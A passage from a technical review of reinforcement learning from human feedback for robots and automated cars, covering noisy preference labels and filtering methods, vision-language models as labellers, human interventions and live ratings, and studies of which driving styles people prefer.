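$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} 0.9^{\,H-t}\, r_t$$

In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps then carry 65 per cent of the weight, so a cup dropped near the start hardly counts. The skipping rule imitates someone who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip. The simulated labeller still answers when two clips are equally good, so the rule doesn't imitate people who can't tell two clips apart.

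Ties and skipped questions did little harm. With a four-legged robot, they even led to better policies than error-free labels did, which fits the suggestion that ties helped the crowd-trained walker early on. Wrong answers caused the damage, and later researchers have mostly tested their algorithms on randomly flipped labels.

A reward model can still learn the right ranking when some labels are randomly flipped, but it needs more labels. By the entropy measure used for choosing questions, a label carries 0.53 bits of information at an error rate of 10 per cent, 0.12 bits at 30 per cent and 0.03 bits at 40 per cent.

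### Dropping labels with implausible losses

*RIME* relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes. A wrong label should therefore have an unusually large loss until the network memorises it, so the algorithm can identify the label and drop it.

The threshold follows from the loss formula. Suppose the reward model gives every correct label a loss of at most ρ. It then gives the correct answer a chance of at least $e^{-\rho}$ and the wrong answer a chance of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$. A wrong label must therefore have a loss of at least

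$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

With ρ at 0.3, this threshold is 1.35. Unfamiliar behaviour also produces large losses, so RIME raises the threshold by the standard deviation of the losses times a factor that falls from 3 to 1 during training. If the standard deviation is 0.5 and the factor is 1, the threshold becomes 1.85, and RIME drops labels to which the reward model gave a probability below 16 per cent. It reverses a label if that probability is below 0.1 per cent.

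All this assumes that the reward model is already roughly right about which labels are correct. Before asking for any preferences, RIME therefore trains the model to predict the bonus that the robot earns for exploring.

The paper tests RIME on several tasks, including some from Meta-World, a standard collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Averaged over five error rates of up to 30 per cent, arms trained with RIME pressed a button in 86 per cent of attempts, compared with 50 per cent for PEBBLE, which has no filter. For sweeping an object into a target area the rates were 52 and 19 per cent, and for hammering a nail 42 and 26 per cent. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the two algorithms performed equally well.

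Filtering didn't remove the need for more labels. With 30 per cent of labels wrong, RIME's success rate at pressing the button was 39 per cent with 10,000 labels and 80 per cent with 20,000. The hammering test at that error rate used 80,000 labels, which would take a person 67 to 111 hours at three to five seconds each.

The paper also reports a small test in which five students from unrelated fields compared clips of a hopping robot, knowing only that it should learn backflips. Nearly 40 per cent of their answers differed from those of a hand-written backflip reward. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. But if the students had made random errors on 40 per cent of all pairs, 100 labels would have carried only about 3 bits of information, which is hardly enough to teach a backflip. The mismatches were probably mostly on pairs that mattered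 little, or reflected a different but workable idea of a backflip, so this result doesn't show that RIME can cope with a true error rate of 40 per cent.

### Three reward models and a few demonstrations

A reward model that filters its own training data can reinforce its early mistakes. To reduce this risk, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that start from different random weights and see the labels in a different order. Each model selects the 60 per cent of labels in a batch with the smallest losses and passes them to the next model, with the third passing its selection to the first.

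TREND also uses expert demonstrations: one for pressing a button, two for opening a drawer and three for hammering a nail. It trains the policy to imitate them before the first preference query, and keeps using them while the policy trains on the learned reward. Their share of the policy's training data falls from half to a quarter over 50,000 steps.

With 40 per cent of labels flipped at random, TREND succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on all three Meta-World tasks. It beat the other methods by nearly 40 percentage points on the button task, 60 on the drawer task and 70 on the hammer task, even though Huang and colleagues gave those methods the same demonstrations.

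However, the demonstrations account for much of the success rate. On the button task, PEBBLE failed completely at this error rate, and exchanging labels between reward models raised success to about 40 per cent. Adding one demonstration raised it to about 90 per cent. A demonstration without the exchange prevented complete failure, but the policy remained weak.

On the hammering task, the exchange raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60 to about 80 per cent. Each model passes on 60 per cent of the labels, so it kept about four fifths of the correct ones and three tenths of the wrong ones. The remaining errors explain why Huang and colleagues still needed the demonstrations, which don't depend on the labeller.

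### Tolerating wrong labels without finding them

Other methods leave the wrong labels in place and limit their influence. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps a set of candidate reward functions and removes those that contradict too many labels in a batch. If up to three labels in a batch of ten may be wrong, a candidate must match at least seven. The true reward always survives, whatever the pattern of errors, as long as no batch contains more than three. On a walking task with 30 per cent of labels flipped, the method earned a return of 417, compared with 277 for a baseline built on PEBBLE's reward learning and 473 for the reference reward. The researchers set the number of tolerated errors to match the actual error rate, which nobody knows for human labellers, although overestimating it somewhat did little harm in one test.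 A wrong reward can also survive if it matches all ten labels, including the three wrong ones, so a labeller who repeats the same mistake could keep it in the set indefinitely.

Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, apply the same allowance to diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Their method adjusts the policy directly, without a reward model. In each of five simulated manipulation tasks, the robot could succeed in several ways, and the labels favoured one. Before training, the robot passed an obstacle on the preferred side in 20 per cent of attempts. This rose to 88 per cent with correct labels and 84 per cent when 30 per cent of the labels were flipped. The robot stacked blocks in the preferred colour order in 26 per cent of attempts before training, 52 per cent with correct labels and 41 per cent with flipped ones. The labels came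 from pairing runs that used the preferred way with runs that didn't, so every pair had a clear answer before the flips.

Conflicting labels needn't be errors, since one person may value a stable gait and another a fast one. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains four reward sub-models and a network that weights them for each segment. With labels from 100 crowd workers on running and walking robots, the average score rose from 77 for a single model to 84. On five robot-arm tasks with labels from ten people, the average success rate rose only from 73 to 75 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Because the weights depend on the segment and not on the labeller, the method can apply different criteria to different kinds of behaviour, but it still averages the answers of two people who disagree about the same pair.

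### Errors that depend on the behaviour

People make labelling errors that depend on what the segments contain, because they struggle with near-equal pairs and overlook particular features. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote rules to simulate several kinds of these errors.

One rule makes labelling errors more likely when two segments are similar. In its basic form, it flips a label with probability $\min(1, 1/d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two segments' recorded states and actions. In their experiments, Li and colleagues instead flipped the labels of the closest pairs until they reached the intended error rate.

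Another rule covers jerky, forceful movement, which can look unstable. With Δ as the difference in average joint torque between the two segments, the chance of a flip is

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,\ln(1+|\Delta|)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta)\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and β sets the strength. With β at 1 and a difference of 3, the chance is 80 per cent if the more forceful segment comes first and 20 per cent if it comes second. This contradicts the paper's own assumption that the order of the segments doesn't matter.

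A third rule flips the pairs for which the reward model predicts the most similar totals, on the assumption that people and the model find the same questions hard. Hybrid rules add this uncertainty to similarity or torque:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\cdot\text{feature score}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{uncertainty score}$$

The pairs with the highest scores get the wrong labels.

### When the filter did worse than no filter

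Li and colleagues tested RIME and PEBBLE on three simulated walking and running robots, with five runs per setting. The table shows total reference reward on HalfCheetah, with RIME's result before PEBBLE's.

| Errors fall on | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 / 635 | 555 / 584 | 473 / 466 | 309 / 234 |
| Pairs that differ in torque | 642 / 600 | 594 / 534 | 440 / 307 | 114 / 135 |
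| Pairs the reward model is unsure about | 550 / 673 | 455 / 488 | 182 / 322 | 2 / 188 |
| Pairs that are similar and uncertain | 562 / 672 | 508 / 634 | 295 / 514 | 0 / 280 |

In the last row, PEBBLE beat RIME at every error rate. At 40 per cent, RIME averaged 0.04 and PEBBLE averaged 280, although PEBBLE's runs varied widely.

The result is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, algorithms without a filter outperform the robust one in most settings, but the supporting count includes every case in which at least one of three unfiltered algorithms beat RIME. RIME did worse than PEBBLE, one of those three, in 18 of the 28 settings with feature-dependent errors on HalfCheetah, 8 of 28 on a two-legged walker and 4 of 28 on a four-legged robot. The original RIME tests also showed no advantage over PEBBLE on HalfCheetah. On the two-legged walker with torque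 errors at 30 per cent, RIME scored 625 and PEBBLE 209. Li and colleagues suggest that errors can be easier to detect when they follow a simple pattern, such as high torque.

Some of the rules also produce more errors than an uncertain person would. Someone who can't tell two segments apart will guess right about half the time, so guessing on the hardest 40 per cent of pairs would make about 20 per cent of all labels wrong. The simulated labeller gets all of those pairs wrong. The uncertainty rule also depends on the reward model being trained, so RIME and PEBBLE received wrong labels on different pairs, and comparing them doesn't completely isolate the filter's effect.

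For robot arms, Li and colleagues report results only for RIME, so we can't tell whether filtering did worse than no filtering. But the type of error clearly mattered. On the hammering task with 10 per cent errors, RIME earned a return of 4,058 with random flips and 1,378 with flips on similar pairs. One possible reason is that a blow that drives the nail and one that just misses can look similar but earn very different rewards. On the button task with 30 per cent errors, RIME earned 2,782 with random flips and 865 with flips on uncertain pairs. Flips that depended on the size of the gripper's movements did less harm than random ones, with a return of 3,477.

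### Why the loss gives no warning

A filter like RIME's compares each label with the reward model's prediction. The losses below show when that comparison can expose an error.

| Predicted chance of the correct answer | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.11 |

With the threshold of 1.85 from the earlier example, the filter removes wrong labels when the reward model is 95 per cent sure of the correct answer. Random flips often fall on such pairs. When the model is only 50 per cent sure, correct and wrong labels have the same loss and both pass the filter. The uncertainty rule puts its errors on these pairs.

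Training on the wrong labels then moves the prediction towards the wrong answer. If the labeller makes the same mistake on similar pairs, the reward model may end up in the situation described in the last row, where the filter drops correct labels and keeps wrong ones. PEBBLE also trains on the wrong labels, but it keeps the correct ones that could offset them. This would explain RIME's collapse on HalfCheetah, although Li and colleagues don't report which labels it dropped. A false grasp that fools every labeller would have the same effect.

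Results with human labels are more mixed. In their PrefMoE paper, Yuan and colleagues adapted RIME's filter to fixed sets of human labels and compared it with a similar reward model without a filter. On running and walking robots, the filter raised the average score from 61 to 67. On the five robot-arm tasks, the averages were practically equal, and the filter did slightly worse on three. The researchers think the filter discarded sensible answers about ambiguous moments, such as the transition from reaching to pushing, but they had no independent check of which labels were wrong.

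They also flipped some of the crowd's labels at random. Each additional 10 per cent of flips lowered the filtered model's score by about 2.5 points and that of a more advanced, unfiltered model by about 6.8. The filter therefore worked as intended against random flips, even when added to human disagreement, but this didn't guarantee a benefit on the original human labels.

### AI models as labellers

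Vision-language models can compare images of robots far more cheaply than a crowd can, and their mistakes aren't random either. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, one such model, to label two tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and using a robot arm to move a football into a goal. The columns give the model's size in billions of parameters. Returns closer to zero are better.

| | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
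|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, pole | 46% | 7% | 0.8% |
| Return with the model's labels, pole | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| Return with as many random flips, pole | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |
| Wrong labels, football | 46% | 36% | 30% |

The smallest model got almost half the labels wrong in the pole task, yet the policy learned far more from them than from labels with the same number of random flips. Most of the errors were on nearly identical pole angles, where a wrong label does little harm. With the two larger models, random flips did less harm than the model's own errors, but those results come from single runs. No policy learned the football task. In one example, the model did not detect that the ball was already in the goal.

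Li and colleagues conclude that the models' errors depend on visible features, much as people's do. They support this with examples and training results, but don't measure how the error rate changes with similarity.

Filtering can limit the harm from some of these errors. When Huang and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash to label the drawer task, 36.4 per cent of its labels were wrong. Training directly on the labels led to about 20 per cent success, adding a demonstration raised this to about 40 per cent, and TREND reached about 90 per cent. On the button and hammering tasks, where up to half of the labels were wrong, TREND also had difficulty.

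More recent measurements still find large differences between models and tasks. *Robometer* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with a reward model trained on robot behaviour, using 500 pairs from each of several datasets. The specialised model's average accuracy was 27.0 per cent higher on pairs that differed in quality. GPT-5-mini saw only the last frame of each recording, so it could not judge how the robot got there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) found that small models labelled most of its robot-arm and kitchen tasks better than chance, but some only barely. Qwen2.5-VL, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini are older or smaller than the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer errors.

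Wu and colleagues, whose rule favours clear pairs, also reduced the number of questions that a vision-language model left unanswered. Their full method reached 88.9 per cent average success on simulated manipulation tasks, 23.3 percentage points above the baselines. Better questions account for only part of that lead, because the method first trains the policy on a reward written by the vision-language model and then switches to preference labels. The method also learned three tasks on a real robot.

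## Trials with live corrections and ratings on robots and game-like tasks

People can also give feedback while a machine is learning, either by taking control of it or by rating its behaviour from moment to moment. This avoids a separate labelling session, but the feedback depends on how quickly people react. Researchers rarely show anyone the same live moment twice, so they seldom know whether a person would respond the same way again.

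### What an intervention reveals

Suppose a robot arm is about to close its gripper beside a cup, and the operator takes control and moves the gripper two centimetres to the left. The computer now has two actions for the same situation, the robot's and the operator's. If the operator was right, the second is better, so the intervention works as a preference label that took no extra time. But the label covers only that moment, and the real mistake may have been to approach the cup from the wrong side two seconds earlier. The intervention also provides little information about the rest of the run, when the operator did nothing.

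Some methods treat a lack of intervention as approval. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes one of them, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which assumes that behavior is good enough when no one intervenes and becomes bad shortly before the person takes control. *MILE* (2025) argues that such methods don't model why a person chose not to intervene. The same objection applies to driver takeovers and thermostat overrides.

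Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observed in simulated driving that a lack of intervention didn't always mean the human expert approved. Sometimes the expert didn't react in time. At other times the expert saw the car drifting but waited for it to recover, or took control too late to prevent a crash. After each intervention, the expert rated the delay from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash nobody could prevent by then). The learning method uses these ratings to compare segments of driving. A segment that ended in an intervention must contain more error than one that didn't, provided the expert was at least as tolerant during the segment that ended in an intervention.

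On the highway task, a policy trained with EIL crashed or left the road on every drive. The rate was 85 per cent for HG-DAgger, which only imitates the expert's driving, and 34 per cent for the new method. The new method's rate rose to 58 per cent when it used the delay the researchers had asked for instead of the delay the expert reported, so the expert's report contained useful information. Because the researchers asked for longer delays as training went on, the experiment doesn't show how late people would normally be. The paper doesn't give the number of experts who took part.

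### Late and imperfect corrections

When it is unclear which step led to an intervention, one way to handle this is to spread the penalty over several steps. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the steps just before an intervention, with smaller penalties for earlier steps because they are less certain to have contributed to the problem. It counts only the first few interventions in each run so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

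Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, instead try to make people step in earlier. The screen shows where a simulated car will be over the next second if it keeps its current action. When the person intervenes, the program assumes they would make the same correction at the next few predicted positions. Performance was best when this assumption covered four steps, or 0.4 seconds. Beyond that, the correction increasingly failed to fit the situation. With real human supervision, the trained car completed 76 per cent of test drives, compared with 1 per cent for EIL. Cai and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the expert always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. In their robot-arm tasks, a trained policy took the human's place.

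Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Q-OIL*. Eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every action, which is higher the sooner success is likely to follow. By this measure, the robot's actions when people intervened were about as good as its actions at other times, but its progress over the steps before an intervention had stalled or reversed.

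This pattern may partly reflect the protocol, under which people intervened when they judged the robot was failing or making too little progress. Stalled progress was also a weak predictor of interventions. On new data, a rule based on it caught 61 per cent of them, but only 17.5 per cent of its predictions were right, compared with 8 per cent for random guesses. Most flagged moments passed without an intervention, which is another reason not to treat inaction as approval.

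The corrections were not reliably better than the robot's actions. The human's action had the higher estimated value in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. In 30.1 per cent of intervention segments, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over. These figures may understate how good the corrections were, because many tasks have several good solutions. If the reference policy has learned to grasp an object from the right, a sensible grasp from the left may score badly. Participants could also only move, open and close the gripper, not rotate it.

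Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their method adds a small bonus to the actions people take during an intervention, but keeps the bonus from raising the value of the steps that led up to it. Otherwise, the robot could learn to get into trouble because a rewarded rescue usually follows. In one test, a two-armed robot trained with this method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while the best competing method never succeeded. On three other real-robot tasks, one person supplied all the interventions.

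### OHP-RL: corrections as preferences

In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. A network classified camera images as success or failure, and the robot's only reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An operator could override the arm at any time with a 3D mouse, and each time the system stored the operator's action as preferred and the robot's proposed action as rejected. A few successful demonstrations provided the first preferred actions.

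The policy learns from the success reward in the usual way, and the stored pairs add a second loss:

$$\beta(s)\,\big(\lVert a-a_{\text{human}}\rVert-\lVert a-a_{\text{robot}}\rVert\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy would now take in situation $s$, and the double bars denote the distance between two actions. If the robot proposed moving 1 centimetre to the right and the operator moved it 2 centimetres to the left, the loss is at its minimum, −3β, for any movement of 2 centimetres or more to the left. The loss therefore doesn't penalise exaggerating the correction, and the success reward has to determine how far the robot moves.

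The factor β, which Mo and colleagues call a gate, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the preference counts. Training pushes it towards 0 in situations where nobody intervened. Where someone did, the target depends on a critic, a network that estimates the future reward of an action:

$$\beta_{\text{target}}=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_{\text{human}})-Q(s,a)\big)$$

Q is the critic's estimate and σ is the logistic function. If the critic still rates the operator's action above the policy's, the target is above 0.5. Because the reward for success is only 1, the two estimates can differ by at most about 1 (ignoring a bonus for varied actions), so the target stays between 0.27 and 0.73. Once the policy matches the operator, the target is 0.5, so the gate reduces the influence of old corrections but never removes it.

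After training, the robot worked without help. The table shows its success rate in per cent.

| Method | Use of interventions | Bell | Ball | Sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Imitates the corrections, with no reward | 64 | 26 | 12 |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the ordinary training data | 98 | 36 | 16 |
| SILRI | Keeps the policy close to one that imitates them | 100 | 46 | 66 |
| HACO | Learns values from them, with no success reward | 0 | 6 | 4 |
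| PVP, modified | Assigns a set value to the start of each correction | 100 | 32 | 34 |
| OHP-RL | Treats them as preferences, weighted by the gate | 100 | 70 | 68 |

OHP-RL has a clear lead only on the ball task. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, but all the percentages are even numbers, which would fit 50 attempts per percentage. In that case, OHP-RL's lead over SILRI on the sandbag task would be one attempt.

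In a further test on the sandbag, the operator only moved the arm away from danger, as someone in a hurry might, instead of guiding it back towards the task. SILRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent and OHP-RL's from 68 to 52. SILRI's larger drop makes sense because it imitates corrections, and copying such a movement exactly doesn't help with the task.

Mo and colleagues also changed the gate on the bell task. With β fixed at 0.5 everywhere, success fell to 76 per cent. When they fixed only the target for intervention situations at 0.5, success stayed at 100 per cent, but the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. So most of the benefit on this easy task came from applying preferences only near places where someone had intervened, and the critic's comparison mainly made the robot faster.

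Corrections can also teach a robot to do a task safely, which a success reward may not. In the bell task, the operator stepped in when the arm approached at an unsafe angle, and after training the arm came down from above. Without the preference loss, it tended to move sideways close to the bell, which could tip the bell over.

The paper refers to "a human operator" without saying how many people took part or how skilled they were. It assumes that the operator's corrections are useful on the whole and doesn't measure how often they were right or whether a second operator would have intervened at the same moments. The sandbag test shows that OHP-RL tolerates one kind of imprecise correction, but the operator made those corrections imprecise on purpose.

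### Credit for mistakes that a person repaired

When an operator's intervention saves a run, ordinary reinforcement learning passes the reward back to all the earlier steps, including the robot's mistakes. For example, if success earns a reward of 1 and each step back multiplies it by 0.98, a bad grasp that the operator repaired 50 steps before the end receives a value of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, even though the robot might have failed without help.

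*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a method called PACT. It first trains a network on 20 demonstrations per task to estimate task progress from camera images and the gripper's position and state. In training, the halfway point of a demonstration counts as half the task done. When a run contains an intervention, PACT searches for an earlier point at which estimated progress dropped by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect segment starts there and ends when progress has begun to rise steadily again, or just before the intervention if it never does.

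If the critic rates the robot's action at the moment of intervention above the operator's, the program then lowers the critic's training targets for the suspect segment by up to the difference between the two ratings. For example, if the critic rates the robot's action at 0.6 and the operator's at 0.5, the target for the last suspect step falls by the full 0.1, but the target for the first falls by only 0.005, because early steps are less certain to have caused the trouble. A separate loss moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the robot's.

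Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a real robot arm. The tasks were pressing down a toaster's lever, inserting a block, picking up a banana, putting an aubergine on a plate and moving a part from one peg to another.

| Average over five tasks | HIL-SERL | PACT |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| Steps under human control during training | 47.1% | 32.3% |
| Training time | 80.7 minutes | 63.0 minutes |

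The largest gain was on the peg task, where success rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent. On the block task after 30 minutes, success was 90 per cent with the full method, 80 per cent without the policy loss and 60 per cent without the critic correction. Correcting the credit therefore seems to matter more than copying the operator.

The suspect segments look like mistakes. In them, the arm's direction differed from that of the nearest demonstration by 64 to 83 degrees, compared with 39 to 55 degrees in normal segments. It is less clear whether the correction is the right size. HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the reward that followed suspect steps by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT's underestimated it by 0.04 to 0.15. Some underestimation is reasonable, since the operator's help contributed to that reward, but nobody knows how much the robot would have earned alone.

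PACT also relies on the operator being right. If the robot's action was better, as the measurements by Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest it sometimes is, the program treats a correct estimate as an error. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) uses the outcome to judge only what the policy does after the intervention, but the policy then learns less from each run.

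Like Mo and colleagues, Liu and colleagues don't state how many operators took part or measure their reliability. Neither group reports that the operators were unaware of which method was running. An operator who expects one method to do better may wait longer before stepping in, which could affect the reported savings in human effort.

### Turning live ratings into comparisons

Pref-GUIDE, a method for learning from live ratings, was tested on game-like tasks that don't involve a robot. One is a modified Atari bowling game, and the others are simulated mazes in which the player searches for treasure or chases an opponent. The ratings come from an earlier study, *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 50 adults with no training in the tasks. Participants watched the program learn and rated it continuously between −1 and 1 by moving a mouse over a scale, for five minutes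 in the bowling game and ten minutes in each maze.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) shows pairs of nearly identical moments, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person rated very differently. Ji and Chen think people reward any exploration at first and later expect the player to head for the goal. The examples make it plausible that people's standards drift, but Ji and Chen don't measure how common this is, and a careless mouse movement or a slow reaction could produce the same mismatch.

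Their remedy is to compare only ratings given close together. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which form 45 pairs, and the behaviour with the higher rating in each pair is labelled as preferred. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the range, the program labels the pair 0.5, a tie. A person whose standards rise over ten minutes can still give usable labels, because those standards hardly change within five seconds. However, the 45 labels contain no more information than the ten ratings, and they can't form a cycle of strict preferences, so they can't show whether the person is self-consistent.

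Differences in reaction time can still misalign feedback when rating windows are short. GUIDE assumes the same constant delay for everyone, but *CREW* (2024) reports that people with faster reactions gave feedback that matched the relevant actions better. With two ratings per second, if someone reacts half a second slower than assumed, each rating is applied to the behaviour just after the one they meant to rate.

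Ji and Chen train one reward model per person. In the voting version, all 50 models vote on each other's pairs, and the average vote becomes the label, so a split vote gives a label closer to a tie than a unanimous vote does. A new reward model learns from these labels and trains the player for another 15 minutes in bowling or 50 minutes in the mazes, with no further human feedback.

The individual version outperformed GUIDE, which predicts the ratings directly, in all three tasks when the ratings came from the 15 people who had scored highest on tests of skills such as reaction speed and mental rotation. With ratings from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. Voting did best in every case, and in both mazes it also beat a reward written by experts.

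Voting draws on 50 people's feedback, while GUIDE and the individual version each use one person's, which gives voting an advantage unrelated to cancelling errors. A single reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons is a fairer baseline. That model did better than voting in bowling but worse in the mazes, where Ji and Chen think people's labels conflicted more.

The votes give a rough check on the participants. The 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30 per cent of the group, and their reward models cast 29 to 30 per cent of the winning votes. Their models therefore voted with the majority about as often as anyone else's, even though the highest scorers had trained better players. Ji and Chen don't report how often the participants agreed with each other, and nobody asked the participants to compare clips directly to see whether they would choose the ones they had rated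 higher.

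## Driving experiments: whether people know which driving style they want

Most people who might judge an automated car can already drive, so developers could record their driving and train the car to copy it. This would make comparisons and ratings unnecessary, but only if people want to be driven the way they drive. In experiments, many passengers prefer a style different from their own, and they often can't tell which drive is their own. Some researchers still assume that people want their own style. In *STAGE*, for example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect users to want a car that closely matches their own habits, and they reduce labelling effort by using written rules instead of people to compare driving styles.

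### Riding in a replay of one's own driving

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption on 15 students. Each student first drove a 15-kilometre simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. They came back another day as passengers, and the computer drove them through four tasks from the route, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car. It did each task in four styles: the student's own recorded driving, an aggressive style, a defensive style and another participant's driving. The order was random, and none of the students knew that their own driving was among the four.

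In pilot trials, some people recognised their own driving by quirks the simulator caused, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. The team therefore adjusted the brake and steering, and reduced the side-to-side wobble without changing the distances between cars. They also changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, but kept the route and traffic conditions.

The students rated each style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each drive a defensiveness score, an average of measures such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. They scaled the measures so that the average participant scored about zero.

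Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task, and the preferred styles were on average more defensive than the students' own. The other six students never preferred another style. Someone choosing at random would pick their own style on all four tasks once in 256 times, so many people seem to like their own driving, although ties for first place may explain part of this.

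On each task, 80 to 93 per cent of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. One student complained that a replay of their own driving left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably". In defensiveness, the style students preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style.

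Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they themselves drive. But the students rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so an equally good explanation of the ratings is that those who enjoyed a ride assumed it resembled their own driving.

### Gentler steering and imperfect replays

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used a more realistic simulator, with a full car cabin on a moving platform. Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness. The other 32 first steered along a five-kilometre rural road, supposedly to get to know it, while the computer controlled the speed and secretly recorded their path. They then rode the same road in a replay of their own drive and in three artificial styles, each in clear weather and in rain.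 The passive style accelerated gently and moved away from oncoming lorries, the sporty style cut curves and allowed stronger acceleration, and the lane-centred style aimed for the middle of the lane.

| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Rides that people named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.4 | 45.3% |
| Lane-centred | 7.9 | 34.4% |
| Own replay | 7.1 | 48.4% |
| Sporty | 5.8 | 79.9% |

After each ride, participants chose one of four descriptions: "passive", "like on rails", "similar to mine" or "sportive". They identified the lane-centred style correctly only slightly more often than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

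However, these figures probably understate what people noticed. The car couldn't hold the middle of the lane perfectly in curves, which made the lane-centred style more like the passive one. The descriptions also overlap, so a gentle driver could call the passive ride "similar to mine", or their own replay "passive", and either answer would count as wrong. But when the researchers asked about the replays at the end, only 18 per cent of participants said they had clearly recognised their own driving. Another 59 per cent said they had noticed some similarities, and 23 per cent said they had noticed none.

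Participants also rated a replay of their own driving below the passive style for satisfaction and trust. This fits the preference for defensive driving that Basu and colleagues found. But a replay reproduces a person's unsteady steering as well as their style, and half of the participants had never driven a simulator before. A fairer test would compare the passive style with a smooth controller that imitates each person's habits.

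Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*, built a controller of this kind for a simulated highway. A neural network learned each driver's usual speed, following distance and timing of lane changes, and conventional controllers carried them out. Twenty-four people experienced an imitation of their own style and versions that were more aggressive or more cautious. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version, and more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to trust the aggressive version more than the imitation. Making every car drive a little more gently than its owner would therefore suit only some people. The team also found links with personality in an analysis they call exploratory. For example, conscientious people liked the cautious version more.

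In all these experiments, people could only choose from a few styles, but *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026) let 14 people adjust the automated driving themselves in a simulator. The participants settled on stable preferences, which often differed from how they drove by hand. They chose automated driving that was slower and smoother, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. The difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven therefore isn't just a result of offering them too few styles.

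### What drivers say about themselves

A developer could also ask people what kind of driver they are. Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024), in *Self-Perception versus Objective Driving Behavior*, compared such answers with driving on real roads. Before the drive, 62 people completed a questionnaire about their habits. They then drove a 72-kilometre route through southern Germany in a car with sensors that recorded its movements and position in the lane. (This study also supplied the settings for the artificial styles in the simulator.)

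The questionnaire answers, taken at face value, would have classed 87 per cent of the drivers as careful, which didn't match the impressions of the researchers' co-drivers. The team therefore scored each person relative to the other participants. Relative scores can show who is more careful than the average participant, but not how careful the average participant is.

The researchers calculated 1,080 correlations between six self-reported styles and 180 measures of driving, and 31 were significant at the 1 per cent level. About 11 would be expected by chance. The significant correlations, positive or negative, were modest, with sizes between 0.33 and 0.47. The strongest was between self-reported risky driving and the spread of forward and backward acceleration, and it explains only about 22 per cent of the differences between drivers in that measure. Most of the others also involved acceleration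 or how abruptly it changed, and few involved the path people took through curves. A questionnaire could therefore provide a rough starting point for a car's driving style, but it couldn't determine how the car should take bends.

### Early learning from comparisons

In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) cited the result by Basu and colleagues as one reason to learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Bıyık and Sadigh had ten people each answer 150 questions about which of two drives they preferred in a simple two-dimensional simulator. The reward was a weighted sum of four features: keeping to the lane, speed, a straight heading and avoiding collisions. The answers only had to determine four weights, which helps explain why so few answers were enough.

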